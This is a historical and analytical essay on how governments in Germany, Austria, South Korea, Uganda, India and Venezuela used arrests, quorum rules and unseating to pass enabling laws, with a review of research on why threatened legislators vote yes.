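The Social Democrats' main objection was that the rule amended the constitution. Article 76 required two thirds of the members to be present, and a rule that treated absent members as present changed that requirement. If they were right, the rule itself needed a two-thirds majority under Article 76, not just an ordinary vote on procedure. In response, the Nazis had the committee resolve that the rule did not amend the constitution. This did not answer the objection, because the committee's power to decide the matter was also in dispute.

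The Centre agreed to the change. Bell's reason was that whether it amended the constitution would be decided elsewhere, not by the committee or the Reichstag. The parties of the centre also said they had always opposed obstruction on principle.

Bell presumably had a court in mind, but there was little reason to expect one to act in time. A court would have had to rule on the attendance rule within hours to affect the vote on the enabling bill. The dismissed ministers of Prussia, the largest German state, had been challenging another of Hindenburg's decrees before the constitutional court since 7 February. According to Schneider, nobody pursued that case after the ministers finally gave up their offices on 27 March.

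The Centre also gave up some of its bargaining power, since it could still vote no but could no longer credibly threaten to stay away. Its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, was negotiating with Hitler over the terms of the party's support on the afternoon of 22 March, the same day the committee approved the rule.

On 23 March Göring put the whole change to a single vote. Members stood to show their support, and he declared, without a count, that an overwhelming majority had adopted it. Schneider argues that the Reichstag abandoned the constitution at this point, before it had voted on the enabling bill. In his view, Article 76 counted members as present only if they took part in the vote. That seems right, because a constitutional quorum offers little protection if the chamber's own rules can count absent members as present.

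### Did Göring cut the quorum to 378?

The attendance rule, which Frick proposed on 20 March, left the quorum at two thirds and changed who counted towards it. Neither the motion of 21 March nor Stöhr's report proposed a smaller membership. Many accounts say instead that Göring got around Article 76 by leaving out the 81 Communists and so lowering the quorum from 432 to 378. The documents support only part of this. Frick, not Göring, raised the figure of 378 on 15 March, and in the same statement he advised against cancelling the Communist seats.

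Göring used the lower figure only after the vote, when he announced the result on 23 March. He said that the legal membership was 566, that two thirds of this was 378, and that two thirds of 378 was 252. He then declared the bill passed. According to Schneider, the legal membership was still 647, which made the quorum 432, and the majority had to be two thirds of the members present, not two thirds of the quorum. Göring's mistakes did not affect the result, because 538 members voted, 444 of them in favour.

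The story may come partly from the Nazis' own account. Morsey quotes a party chronicle in which Hans Volz wrote, under 5 March, that the Reichstag in practice had only 566 members because the Communists were not admitted. The Communist seats legally existed until 31 March, when the government cancelled them with a statute issued under the Enabling Act.

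## Austria, South Korea, Uganda and India, 1934 to 1976

Austria's parliament stopped functioning the same month the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss's coalition held 83 of the 165 seats in the National Council, the lower house, a majority of one. On 4 March 1933 a quarrel over a vote on a railway strike led the Council's three presidents to resign one after another, leaving nobody to preside. Dollfuss announced that parliament had eliminated itself, and governed by decree under a 1917 law on the wartime economy.

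### Austria: the rump of 30 April 1934

The third president, Sepp Straffner, tried to undo the resignations. He reasoned that without a successor he had to keep his duties until the Council elected new presidents, and he called a sitting for that purpose on 15 March. According to the minutes, which run to barely two pages (Austrian Parliament, 1933), he opened the sitting early because his two secretaries had told him that plainclothes police meant to keep deputies out. The shorthand writers could not get in either, so the secretaries took the minutes. Straffner remarked that the government itself had asked in its proclamation of 7 March for the Council to be put back in working order. He announced that he would file a criminal complaint and closed the sitting without being able to name a date for the next one.

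The police only had to stop the Council from electing presidents, because once it had done so, Dollfuss could no longer have said that it was unable to meet.

In February 1934 the Austrian government put down a Social Democratic uprising, banned the party and annulled its 72 seats by decree. It then wanted parliament's approval for a new constitution. A press telegram of 27 April, which the Taranaki Daily News printed as *Austrian House Meets* (1934), said that parliament would assemble for one day, approve the constitution and dissolve. It did so on 30 April. By the figures usually given, 76 deputies attended and voted 74 to two in favour.

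The constitution then in force required at least half the members to be present for a constitutional law, and two thirds of the votes cast. With 165 members, the quorum was 83, and the sitting was seven short. The government argued that the Social Democrats' seats no longer existed, which left 93 members and a quorum of 47, which the sitting met. This argument depended on the cabinet having the power to unseat elected members by a decree based on a law about the wartime economy. If it had no such power, the membership was still 165. The constitution also required a referendum for a total revision, and the government never held one.

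The exclusions decided the result. If the 72 Social Democrats had attended and voted no, the vote would have been tied at 74. With 74 votes in favour, the government could win only if no more than 37 members voted against, so it had to keep out at least 37 of its 74 opponents. It could have kept out up to 65 and still had the 83 members required by the old quorum. Removing all 72 secured the majority but left only 76 members, too few for that quorum. Removing fewer was also risky, because the remaining Social Democrats could have walked out and left the same 76. The government therefore needed to reduce the total membership, which required annulling seats and not just imprisoning members.

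The deputies also passed an enabling law that gave the cabinet all of parliament's powers, including the power to amend the constitution. Austria-Forum's *Maiverfassung* describes the executive as having complete control over the legislature under the new system. On 13 March 1938, almost four years after Austrian Nazis killed Dollfuss, the cabinet used the enabling law to declare Austria part of Germany, giving the annexation (the Anschluss) a formal basis.

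Later arguments about these events in Austria have tended to follow party lines. Wenninger (2022) points out that all sides overlook a broad range of conservative and liberal critics who had no sympathy for the Social Democrats but also protested against the breach of the constitution.

### South Korea: members brought in to vote

Under South Korea's constitution in 1952, the National Assembly elected the president, and Syngman Rhee had reason to doubt that it would re-elect him. He wanted the public to elect the president instead, which required a constitutional amendment supported by two thirds of all members. The fullest account of what followed is a report by the United Nations (1952), whose commission for Korea was in Busan, the wartime capital, throughout the crisis. It gives the membership as 183 and the number required as 123, although two thirds of 183 is exactly 122. The report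 treats the requirement as one of attendance, but the constitution required that many votes in favour, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against.

Rhee's first attempt failed in January by 143 votes to 19. His supporters then campaigned to "recall" members, using posters, petitions and demonstrations outside the chamber, although the constitution had no recall procedure. On 19 April, 123 members introduced a rival amendment to make the cabinet answerable to the Assembly. They had just enough votes to pass it if they all voted in favour.

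Martial law came into force in Busan at 12:01 a.m. on 25 May. The government blamed guerrillas. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the proclamation, the American embassy concluded that martial law was a political manoeuvre, and that Rhee was doing all he could to deny the Assembly a quorum because the Assembly could end martial law. On the morning of 26 May, military police stopped an official bus carrying 45 members to a sitting. The members refused to show identity cards to soldiers. After the bus had stood in the sun for some hours, the police had it towed to a police station with the members still inside, and held most of them for 28 hours.

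More than fifty members were then in some form of detention. The constitution forbade such arrests without the Assembly's consent, except when the police caught a member in the act, and the martial law statute repeated the rule. The number soon fell to twelve, but since the government had charged nobody, no member could tell who would be next, and several went into hiding. With fifty of its 183 members detained, the Assembly could still have met its quorum of 92 for ordinary business, so about forty others must also have been missing on the first two days, when it lacked a quorum.

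The votes that the United Nations commission recorded between January and July trace what happened to the Assembly:

| Date in 1952 | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Rhee's first amendment | 19 | 143 | 1 |
| 29 February | Resolution against the recall campaign | 110 | 49 | 6 |
| 28 May | End martial law | 96 | 3 | – |
| 30 May | Release the detained members | 93 | 0 | – |
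| 19 June | Open the trial of members to the public | 84 | 0 | – |
| 23 June | Treat Rhee's term as ending on 15 August | 83 | 2 | – |
| 4 July | Compromise amendment | 163 | 0 | 3 |

The vote of 28 May legally obliged Rhee to end martial law, but he ignored it for two months. A similar vote in December 2024 placed the same obligation on a later president.

Both sides also tried boycotts. On 2 June, 52 of Rhee's supporters stopped attending to deny the Assembly a quorum. They returned on 16 June, the first day it could consider his revised amendment. Five days later the opposition Democratic Nationalists walked out to prevent a two-thirds vote. They needed 61 members to withhold their votes, but the party had 32 members by the commission's count in August.

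Meanwhile a court martial was trying seven members in secret for taking part in a communist conspiracy. On 28 June a crowd demanding that the Assembly dissolve itself kept most members inside the building for four hours and beat one who tried to leave. Officials told the chairman that nobody at the home ministry was available to send more police. The minister eventually arrived, apologised for the delay, and told the members that they had made great mistakes that had aroused the people.

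Until this point, the government had mostly benefited from members' absence, but it needed them back to pass an amendment. On 2 July it announced that police would "guide and escort" anyone who failed to attend, and that evening the police began searching for absent members. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the July session says that scores of members spent consecutive nights in the hall. The government gave them food and blankets, and had the seven defendants brought from their trial to take part.

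On the evening of 4 July, 166 members were present. Nobody debated the substance of the bill, although some members protested against the procedure and the pressure. They voted by standing, so everyone in the hall could see who stayed seated. The bill passed by 163 votes to none.

The police could force members to attend, but that alone did not secure their votes. At the end of May, a motion by Rhee's supporters to censure the United Nations commission had won only 53 votes from the 122 members present. Rhee now needed 123 votes, so about seventy more members had to side with him. Some of the shift came from a real compromise. The prime minister, Chang Taek-sang, had looked for terms that both sides could accept, and the final text, unlike Rhee's first bill, let the Assembly remove a cabinet under certain conditions. But Rhee was also threatening to dissolve the Assembly within days, which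 he had no constitutional power to do, and the members had just seen how the police responded to a mob. CIA's *Current Political Situation in South Korea* (1952), a memorandum written less than three weeks later, attributes the result to intimidation and to the members' loss of hope that the United States or the United Nations would intervene.

Prosecutors withdrew the charges against the seven on 28 July, the day martial law ended, but reserved the right to renew them. Rhee won the popular election on 5 August with about three quarters of the vote.

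### Uganda: a constitution in the pigeonholes

Milton Obote, Uganda's prime minister, had five of his ministers arrested at a cabinet meeting on 22 February 1966. Within days he had suspended the 1962 constitution and taken over the powers of the president, who was also king of Buganda, the country's largest kingdom. On 15 April he put a new constitution to the National Assembly that made him executive president. Members had not read it. He told them they would find copies in their pigeonholes, and it became known as the pigeonhole constitution. By most accounts troops surrounded the building. The vote, taken after opposition members had walked out, is usually given as 55 to 4.

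The 1962 constitution required the votes of two thirds of all members for an amendment, and further consents for the clauses that protected the kingdoms. In an assembly of about ninety, an ordinary amendment needed at least sixty votes, so 55 would not have been enough, even with the soldiers outside. Withholding the text did help Obote, because members who have not seen a bill cannot propose changes to it or find out which colleagues object to the same clause, and can only say yes or no to the prime minister.

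The High Court considered the result in *Ex parte Matovu* (1966). Michael Matovu, a county chief in Buganda detained under emergency powers, applied for his release. To decide whether the detention was lawful, the judges had to know which constitution was in force.

The government argued that this was a political question and not one for a court. The judges agreed that the legality of the government itself was a political matter, but said a court could decide whether a constitution was valid. They found that the events between February and April could only properly be described in law as a revolution, since Obote had made no pretence of following the 1962 procedure.

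That finding might seem to condemn the new constitution, but the judges used it to uphold the document. They relied on the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that every legal system rests on a basic norm, an assumption that people ought to obey its first constitution. If a revolution fails, its leaders are criminals under the old constitution. If it succeeds, and people by and large behave as the new rules require, the assumption moves to the new constitution and the old one stops being law. Pakistan's Supreme Court had used the theory in 1958 to validate a coup. The Ugandan judges set out four requirements:

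- there had been an abrupt political change;
- the old constitution had not provided for it;
- the change destroyed the old legal order, apart from what the new one kept;
- the new constitution was effective.

The judges found all four conditions met. Part of the evidence came from the government's own officials. The International Law Reports abstract of *Uganda v. Commissioner of Prisons, Ex parte Matovu* (2021) mentions a foreign ministry affidavit stating that other countries had recognised the new government.

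On this reasoning the Assembly's vote made no difference to the constitution's validity. The court would have reached the same judgment if the count of 55 to 4 had been reversed, provided that Obote stayed in control and officials obeyed him. In 1957 West Germany's constitutional court had likewise judged the Enabling Act mainly by whether the new order had established itself. The vote may still have had a practical use, because it gave officials a reason to obey, and the court went on to assess their obedience. Asking a court whether a new order is effective so soon after the change is also somewhat circular, because a judgment in the order's favour helps to make it effective.

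Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity* lists *Matovu* alongside coup cases from Rhodesia, Ghana and Nigeria, and the courts did not all rule the same way. In 1970 Ghana's court declined to apply Kelsen's theory in a case about a dismissed official, and in 1972 Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled the decision that the Ugandan judges had followed.

In a lecture at Makerere University in Kampala, Oloka Onyango (2015) described two legacies of the case as ghosts. The first is the court's support for Obote's overthrow of the constitution, which, according to the lecture, paved the way for military dictatorship. The second comes from the judges' decision to overlook defects in the form of Matovu's application because a person's liberty was at stake. Ugandan lawyers later built a large body of public interest litigation on that part of the judgment.

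### India: detentions the majority did not need

On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court annulled the election of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, to parliament. On 25 June the president proclaimed a state of emergency on her advice, and the police began detaining opposition leaders without trial. Over the next seventeen months parliament passed three major constitutional amendments while some of its members were in jail.

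An amendment to India's constitution needs the votes of more than half the total membership of each house, and of at least two thirds of those present and voting. The Lok Sabha, the lower house, had about 520 members at the time, so the first requirement came to about 261 votes. Detaining opponents could help only with the second requirement, because detained members still counted toward the total membership.

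On the morning of 23 July the house approved the emergency by 336 votes to 59 (Lok Sabha, 1975). Tridib Chaudhuri then read a statement, explaining on behalf of most of the opposition parties that they saw no further purpose in taking part because the government had suspended members' right to put questions, the censor had kept their speeches out of the newspapers, and leading members were in prison. They left, and that afternoon the house passed the Thirty-eighth Amendment, which barred courts from reviewing the president's reasons for proclaiming an emergency or issuing ordinances. According to the Lok Sabha division list, 342 members voted for it and one, S. A. Shamim, against.

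The Thirty-ninth Amendment followed on 7 August. It removed disputes over the prime minister's election from the ordinary courts and declared Gandhi's own election valid despite the Allahabad judgment. It also protected about forty other laws from challenge. In the Lok Sabha debate, one member said the bill had reached him at 6.30 that morning, and another said 8.15. Mohan Dharia refused to consent to laws that nobody had had time to read. Indrajit Gupta, a communist who supported the emergency, complained that members were entitled to know what they were passing, but voted for the bill. Another member accused the minister for parliamentary affairs of physically pressuring a colleague to drop his amendments, which the minister denied. The bill passed by 336 votes to none.

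According to The Leaflet (2022), an Indian legal news site, the upper house passed the bill on 8 August, state assemblies ratified it on Saturday the 9th, and the president signed it on the 10th. The Supreme Court was due to hear Gandhi's appeal on the 11th.

The government would have won these votes without the detentions or the walkout. Under the two-thirds rule, opponents needed 172 votes to defeat the 342 cast for the Thirty-eighth Amendment. The police were holding 21 members of the Lok Sabha. If all of them had joined the 59 who voted against the emergency that morning, the opposition would have had 80 votes, and the amendment would still have passed with 81 per cent.

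The same holds for the Forty-second Amendment of November 1976, the most sweeping of the three. Among other things, it barred courts from questioning constitutional amendments. The Leaflet reports that five members of the Lok Sabha opposed it while 21 members of parliament were in jail. Any amendment that met the first test had at least 261 votes, so opponents would have needed 131 to block it.

Only the government's own members could have defeated it. If all 80 opponents had been present for the Thirty-eighth Amendment, 61 of the 342 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. Detention may have mattered here, since the prisoners included Chandra Shekhar, a prominent dissident in Gandhi's own Congress party. In the August debate, Gupta remarked that the people who used to meet at Chandra Shekhar's house had not vanished and were "all somewhere around". None of them voted against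 the bill that day. The division list does not show whether fear, party discipline or agreement kept them in line.

Ministers gave a different reason for the detentions. Jagjivan Ram, who moved the resolution approving the emergency, told the house that detention was better than prosecution because a trial would have allowed the prisoners' propaganda to continue. By that account, the government detained them to silence them across the country, and their absence from parliament was incidental.

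Gandhi's opponents argued in the Supreme Court that the 1975 amendments were void because the government had locked up members who were entitled to vote. The judges rejected this in November 1975, for reasons that were not equally strong. Justice Chandrachud reasoned that the absence of 21 members of one house and 10 of the other could not have changed the outcome, which leaves room for a different answer in a closer vote. Justice Mathew held that parliament had the privilege of securing the attendance of members whom the authorities had illegally detained, and that its proceedings remained lawful if it chose not to use that privilege. His reasoning would apply however close the vote. As under Article 37 of the Weimar Constitution, the protection belonged to the chamber, so the majority that gained from the arrests controlled it. Justice Beg thought that the constitution barred courts from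 examining the matter at all.

In the same judgment the court struck down the clause that had validated Gandhi's election, but it upheld the election under an election law that parliament had changed retroactively in August. Gandhi lost power at the general election of March 1977, and the new Janata government began restoring the constitution through two further amendments. The Indian Parliament's *Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment) Act, 1978* removed what was left of the article on the prime minister's election and rewrote the articles on emergencies, which undid the ban on judicial review. Gandhi and her party voted for it. In 1980 the Supreme Court, in *Minerva Mills*, struck down the parts of the Forty-second Amendment that gave parliament unlimited power to amend the constitution and shielded a wide class of laws from challenges based on fundamental rights. Other parts survive, including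 a list of citizens' duties and, as ThePrint notes, the changes to the preamble.

The Forty-fourth Amendment also raised the threshold for parliament to approve an emergency to the double majority required for a constitutional amendment. A simple majority of the Lok Sabha can now end an emergency, and a tenth of its members can demand a special sitting to consider doing so. The higher threshold would not have prevented the emergency of 1975, because the vote of 336 to 59 would have met it comfortably.

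## Why threatened legislators vote yes: research since 2006

Arrests and attendance rules rarely produced an enabling majority by themselves. About seventy members of South Korea's National Assembly changed sides in 1952. In March 1933 the German Catholic parties, which had supported the Weimar Republic, helped pass the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. In both cases, these members were present and could legally have voted no.

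### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a legislator opposes a bill but expects to suffer for voting against it. The legislator votes no only if

p × v + e > c.

Here p is the chance that the legislator's vote decides the result, v is how much the legislator values stopping the bill, and e is the value of having refused, whatever the result. That value covers conscience, reputation and the good opinion of voters. Finally, c is the expected punishment for voting no, beyond anything the legislator would suffer anyway.

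Some invented numbers show how much depends on p. Take again the hypothetical chamber of 100, with 55 members for a bill that needs two thirds, 45 against, and everyone present. It takes 34 no votes to block the bill, so one opponent's vote is pivotal only if exactly 33 of the other 44 opponents also vote no. For every opponent, v is 100, e is 5 and c is 15, so refusing is worthwhile only if p is above 0.1. The value of p depends on how likely each opponent thinks the others are to refuse, assuming they decide independently:

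| Expected chance that each colleague refuses | p | p × v + e | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.138 | 18.8 | No |
| 70% | 0.105 | 15.5 | No |
| 60% | 0.015 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.0004 | 5.0 | Yes |

A rumour that lowers the expected chance from 70 to 60 per cent is enough to change every opponent's vote. The bill then passes by 100 votes to none because its opponents believe it will pass, although 45 members wanted to stop it, 11 more than they needed.

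Taken literally, the formula also implies a yes vote when almost all members refuse. At 90 per cent refusal, p is only 0.002, because the bill is likely to fail whatever one member does. But c would probably fall too, since a government that has lost the vote has more people to punish and fewer powers to punish them with. Once c drops below e, members refuse even if their votes make no difference. Members whose e exceeds c from the start vote no even when they are sure to lose.

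### Buying a committee for a few pennies

A low chance of being pivotal can also make votes very cheap to buy. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost by rewarding pivotal votes differently from others. In an earlier draft, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and build on it. The sale needs two votes, and all three neighbours oppose it.

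Suppose the sale would cost each of the three neighbours the equivalent of $10,000. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is pivotal. If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's own vote changes nothing except whether they get the penny. If the other two split, a yes vote approves the sale, but the developer's $10,000 covers the loss and the neighbour still gains the penny. Voting yes is therefore better in every case. All three vote yes, so no single vote is pivotal. The developer pays three cents, and the neighbours lose $30,000 between them. They could agree beforehand to vote no, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

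The result holds for a committee of any size and any majority short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer has to compensate everyone.

The model makes strong assumptions. A single briber always keeps promises, sees every vote and can make each payment depend on how everyone voted. Members care about the decision but not about their own votes, and they cannot make enforceable contracts with one another. Dal Bó then relaxes these assumptions in turn. If the briber can offer only a flat payment for a yes vote, two of the three neighbours need full compensation, so the price rises to 2v. If members also lose e by voting yes, the price is the lesser of 3e and 2(v + e).

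Under a secret ballot the briber can pay only according to the result, which again means compensating a majority in full. Dal Bó concludes that general elections should be secret, since ordinary voters answer to nobody for their choice. Legislators, however, answer to voters, who can replace those who sold their votes if the votes are public. Public voting is therefore better if pressure from voters is strong and well informed. With v at 100 and e at 5, the pressure is much too weak, since buying a three-member committee costs 15 if votes are public and 210 if they are secret.

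Unlike a bribe, a threat costs nothing if everyone obeys it. Requiring unanimity makes bribery expensive, but it does not protect members who can be credibly threatened one by one.

The second difference appears under a secret ballot. A government that cannot tell who voted no can only punish the whole chamber if the bill fails, so the punishment depends on p, just as v does. A member then votes no if p × v + e is more than p × c, which is true at any p with the numbers used above. Even if the collective punishment were 150, members would give in only if p were above 0.1, so believing that the bill will pass anyway now makes it safer to refuse. But nobody can give members credit for a secret refusal, so e shrinks to the value of following their own conscience.

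Promises that depend on a vote being pivotal are complicated, and few real governments would make them. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, reach a similar result with simpler offers. In their model, the cheapest way to guarantee that a proposal passes is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority. Each member accepts because the proposal will pass even without their vote. Larger committees, open voting and voting in turn make this cheaper, while a high majority requirement and a diverse membership make it more expensive.

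Dal Bó also suggests that political parties can protect legislators, because party discipline makes agreements between legislators enforceable. But discipline can also help those putting pressure on them. In 1933 Hitler only had to persuade the Centre Party's leaders, above all Kaas, to have a good chance of gaining all the party's votes.

### Adding threats to bribes

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella 2006) takes its title from the choice between silver and lead that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. In its model, a pressure group makes a single official one take-it-or-leave-it offer that combines a bribe with a credible threat. The official gives in if the bribe and the avoided punishment together are worth at least as much as the official would lose by granting the favour. If granting the favour means a loss of 10 and the punishment would mean a loss of 6, a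 bribe of 4 is enough.

Threats therefore make bribes cheaper, so groups with less to gain can afford to corrupt officials. The official in the example ends up 6 worse off whether he accepts too small a bribe or takes the punishment. Dal Bó and colleagues infer that threats drive able people out of public life. They also find that immunity from prosecution can reduce corruption where courts are weak, because it removes the threat of a malicious lawsuit.

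A group pays a bribe when the official accepts, but it has to carry out a threat only when the official refuses. It can therefore intimidate many officials while carrying out few threats. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Two months later, as Dal Bó and colleagues recount, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

Later research also offers some evidence that criminal groups use violence against politicians they cannot bribe. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that higher pay exposed them to more criminal violence.

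A legislature is harder to threaten than a lone official in one respect, because if many members refuse together, somebody has to punish them all. Whether they do depends on what they expect of each other, except in cases like the story of the three neighbours, where voting yes is best whatever the others do. Under an ordinary threat, these expectations can decide the result, and the economic models do not explain where they come from.

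### How members align with one another

*Ruling Oneself Out* (Ermakoff, 2008) takes up that question by comparing the Reichstag's vote with one in France seven years later. Germany had defeated France by June 1940, and the new head of government, Marshal Philippe Pétain, signed an armistice. His deputy, Pierre Laval, then asked parliament to give Pétain's government full powers, including the power to issue a new constitution. Parliament met in a casino in the spa town of Vichy on 10 July. *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck) reports that 669 of its 847 members took part, of whom 569 voted for the act, 80 voted against it, and 20 abstained.

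The usual explanations for such votes are coercion, miscalculation and ideology. Ermakoff considers all three incomplete or misleading.

There was certainly coercion at Vichy. Military police surrounded the casino, officially to protect the members, and Laval had talked of labour camps. But Ermakoff argues in an essay for Politika that the effect of a threat depends on how a group interprets it. His main example is the German Social Democrats, who were in more danger than the Centre and still voted no.

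Ermakoff thinks that false beliefs about the new rulers were mostly a result of the yes votes, not their cause. Oskar Farny, a Centre deputy in 1933, excused himself after the war by claiming that nobody at the time could have known what Hitler would do. But in February 1933 his party colleague Eugen Bolz, the prime minister of Württemberg, had publicly warned that the Nazis believed the state was entitled to do anything. A confidential party memo written in early March discussed the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. In France, Laval told members that he wanted to align the country with the totalitarian states.

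Some members secretly welcomed the end of parliamentary rule, and ideology would explain their votes, but others were plainly unhappy. Friedrich Dessauer of the Centre described the decision as one of the hardest of his life, and some French members who voted yes left the room in tears. This evidence against ideology is weaker than the evidence against miscalculation, since a person can be attracted to an authoritarian government and still be upset about voting for one.

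In Ermakoff's own explanation, a few members of a threatened group have made up their minds and will act on their own. Most have not, and want above all to do what the rest of the group does. Kaas put this openly to the Centre's deputies on 23 March. According to the diary of one of them, Clara Siebert, he said that nobody could bear the responsibility of an individual vote, and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". But if everybody waits to see what the group will do, the group has no position to follow. Ermakoff describes three ways out of this:

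- In sequential alignment, a few members commit themselves publicly, and each new commitment brings in others.
- Members can use local knowledge, which means finding out from colleagues in private conversation how they intend to vote.
- In tacit alignment, members work out what the others will do from a public event that they all know about.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the first process mathematically in 1978. Suppose one of ten members will vote yes regardless, a second will if one other has, a third if two others have, and so on. All ten end up voting yes. If the second member instead waits for two others, only the first votes yes. Two groups with almost identical opinions can therefore produce opposite results.

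Tacit alignment suggests that soldiers around a chamber can influence even members they don't frighten. Every member can see the soldiers and knows that the others have seen them too. A member who is not afraid may still conclude that the others are, and that few of them would join him in voting no.

Ermakoff uses archives, personal testimony, statistics and formal decision theory. The contemporary German documents include minutes of party meetings, letters and notes such as Siebert's. Testimony given after the war is less reliable, and his own argument implies that it should be full of convenient justifications.

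French members had less of a group to follow. Lacroix and colleagues note that the political parties had collapsed and that, two days before the vote, fewer than 300 members had reached Vichy. Members received the text only on 9 July, so organising a refusal would have been very difficult, whereas the government's supporters had already declared their position.

### The critics and Ermakoff's replies

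In 2010, *Social Science History* published three comments on the book and a reply. Howard Kimeldorf's largely admiring comment, *Social Science as If History Mattered* (2010), treats both votes as the outcome of open and democratic procedures, which is too generous to the German case. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag*, the Nazi leadership sent SS troops into the building where the Reichstag was meeting to intimidate the other parties. Because the Communists were shut out, Ermakoff's theory can explain only how the remaining members voted.

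Ari Adut argued that many members in July 1940 may have expected retaliation, and that Ermakoff should not play down opportunism. In his reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), Ermakoff accepts that a theory of decisions has to deal with motives. In a later essay for Politika, he adds that people may vote the same way for different reasons. A few ambitious members may move first, and others may follow out of fear or uncertainty.

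This answers the point about opportunism quite well, but it also supports much of the argument about retaliation. Members want to hide in a group because the threat makes it dangerous to stand alone. Coercion and alignment are therefore more parts of one explanation than rival explanations. In the simple model, c depends on how many others refuse, and members use alignment to estimate that number.

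Alignment explains why members vote together, but the same process could produce a unanimous no. This is probably the most serious difficulty with the theory, and John R. Hall's comment raises it in its title, *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality*. *Motives and Alignments* takes up this indeterminacy as one of three main issues. Ermakoff considers it part of the finding, because it means that surrender was never inevitable. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since after the fact he can describe either result as alignment.

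### The Social Democrats and the Centre

An individual deputy had almost no chance of deciding the vote of 23 March 1933. With 538 members voting, 86 of the 444 supporters would have had to switch to no to defeat the bill. The Centre had only 73 seats, so it could not have defeated the bill alone. With p close to zero, a deputy in the model refuses only if e is larger than c.

Because c measures only the extra punishment for voting no, the party in the most danger would not necessarily give in first. The Nazis were already persecuting the Social Democrats, so a yes vote might not have made them much safer. The Centre still had more to lose, including the civil service jobs that Göring had suggested threatening.

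Ermakoff denies in Politika that the Social Democrats had nothing left to lose, and reports that some of them saw abstention as a way to reach an accommodation with the regime. For those deputies c was well above zero, so e must have been higher still. But nobody measured either value before the vote, and if the only evidence for a high e is that a deputy voted no, the model does not explain that vote.

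Recent work on the Weimar Republic offers a reason for the difference. Benedek (2026), in *Weimar Lessons in division and unity*, describes how the Nazi idea of a national community separated those who belonged to it from those cast outside. Catholic politicians could still hope to be included, and so had something to gain from voting yes. Social Democrats had much less reason for hope. The article is about polarisation in general and does not analyse how deputies voted.

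Ermakoff's theory is better at explaining the unity within each party. Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth all spoke against the bill at the Centre's meeting on the afternoon of 23 March, yet the party voted for it without a single no. A threat from the government does not easily explain why people who had just declared their opposition dropped it. They also faced pressure not to break with their colleagues, as did any Social Democrats who wanted to abstain. This pressure strengthened whichever side was already dominant in the party, and the model's e and c help to explain which side that was.

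### A statistical test on the French vote

The French record allows a more systematic test, because the official journal printed how each member voted. Lacroix and colleagues combined the votes with biographies of all 847 members. They focused mainly on political families whose founders had opposed earlier authoritarian regimes or supported the republic. Of the 57 voting members from such families, 12 (21 per cent) refused. The rate was 11 per cent among members with no political family and 8 per cent among those from other political families.

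Political orientation made a larger difference. After allowing for age, occupation, region and other characteristics, members on the left were 32 percentage points more likely to vote no than members on the right, and those in the centre were 14 points more likely. But ideology cannot fully explain the vote, because the lower house came from the 1936 election, which had brought a left-wing coalition to power, and 85 per cent of those who took part at Vichy still voted yes.

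Greater danger did not reliably make members more compliant. Freemason members were 12 points more likely to refuse, even though Pétain's supporters had been attacking the Freemasons. Members from areas under German occupation were about 10 points more likely to refuse. Being Jewish made no measurable difference, although Jewish members had good reason to fear a regime aligned with Nazi Germany. Lacroix and colleagues suggest that Freemasons felt responsible to their fellow members, which would make them less sensitive to pressure inside parliament. In the model, an outside group of this kind raises e.

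Legislators from pro-democratic families who voted no tended to have less experience and prominence inside parliament, and stronger ties outside it. This fits Ermakoff's theory, because people who depend less on their colleagues have less reason to copy them. Self-interest is a less likely motive, since legislators from these families were about 10 percentage points more likely to join the resistance later. But the numbers are small. Of the 57 legislators from these families, 12 voted no, and six or seven would have done so at the rate of those without a political family.

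## Unseated members, disputed quorums and court rulings, 2013 to 2019

Unseating a legislator removes the risk that they will vote no despite threats. An elected government can often do this through prosecutors, electoral officials and judges, and needs soldiers only to guard the door. This happened in Venezuela in 2013 and in the Maldives from 2017. In Uganda, security men used the older method of dragging members out of the chamber, and judges then had to decide whether a law passed after such violence was valid.

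### Venezuela: the ninety-ninth vote

In October 2013 President Nicolás Maduro asked Venezuela's National Assembly for the power to legislate by decree for a year. He said he needed it to fight corruption and an "economic war" against the country, where inflation had reached 54 per cent, according to DW's *Venezuela extends Maduro's powers* (2013). His predecessor, Hugo Chávez, had used four such laws in 14 years.

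An enabling law needed the votes of three fifths of all members, or 99 of 165. LatinNews' *Congress prepares to enable Maduro* (2013) notes that the opposition held about 40 per cent of the seats. The government was one vote short.

On 12 November the Assembly lifted the immunity of María Mercedes Aranguren, an opposition member accused of embezzlement and conspiracy. She had won her seat as a government ally before changing sides. Her alternate, Carlos Flores, took her place and supplied the missing vote. The bill passed its first reading two days later and its final reading on 19 November, with the minimum number of votes required, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2013), a Trotskyist outlet critical of Maduro.

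Aranguren said in a Reuters report carried by Stabroek News that the government had invented the charges to get its last vote, and urged it to "at least pretend". The timing supports her, because more than a month earlier Caracas Chronicles' *The Habilit-ation condemnation overreaction* (2013) had named Flores as the likely ninety-ninth vote. This shows that observers knew what Aranguren's removal would achieve, though it does not prove that the charges were false. In July, the Assembly had also lifted the immunity of another opposition member, Richard Mardo, over allegations of money laundering and tax fraud.

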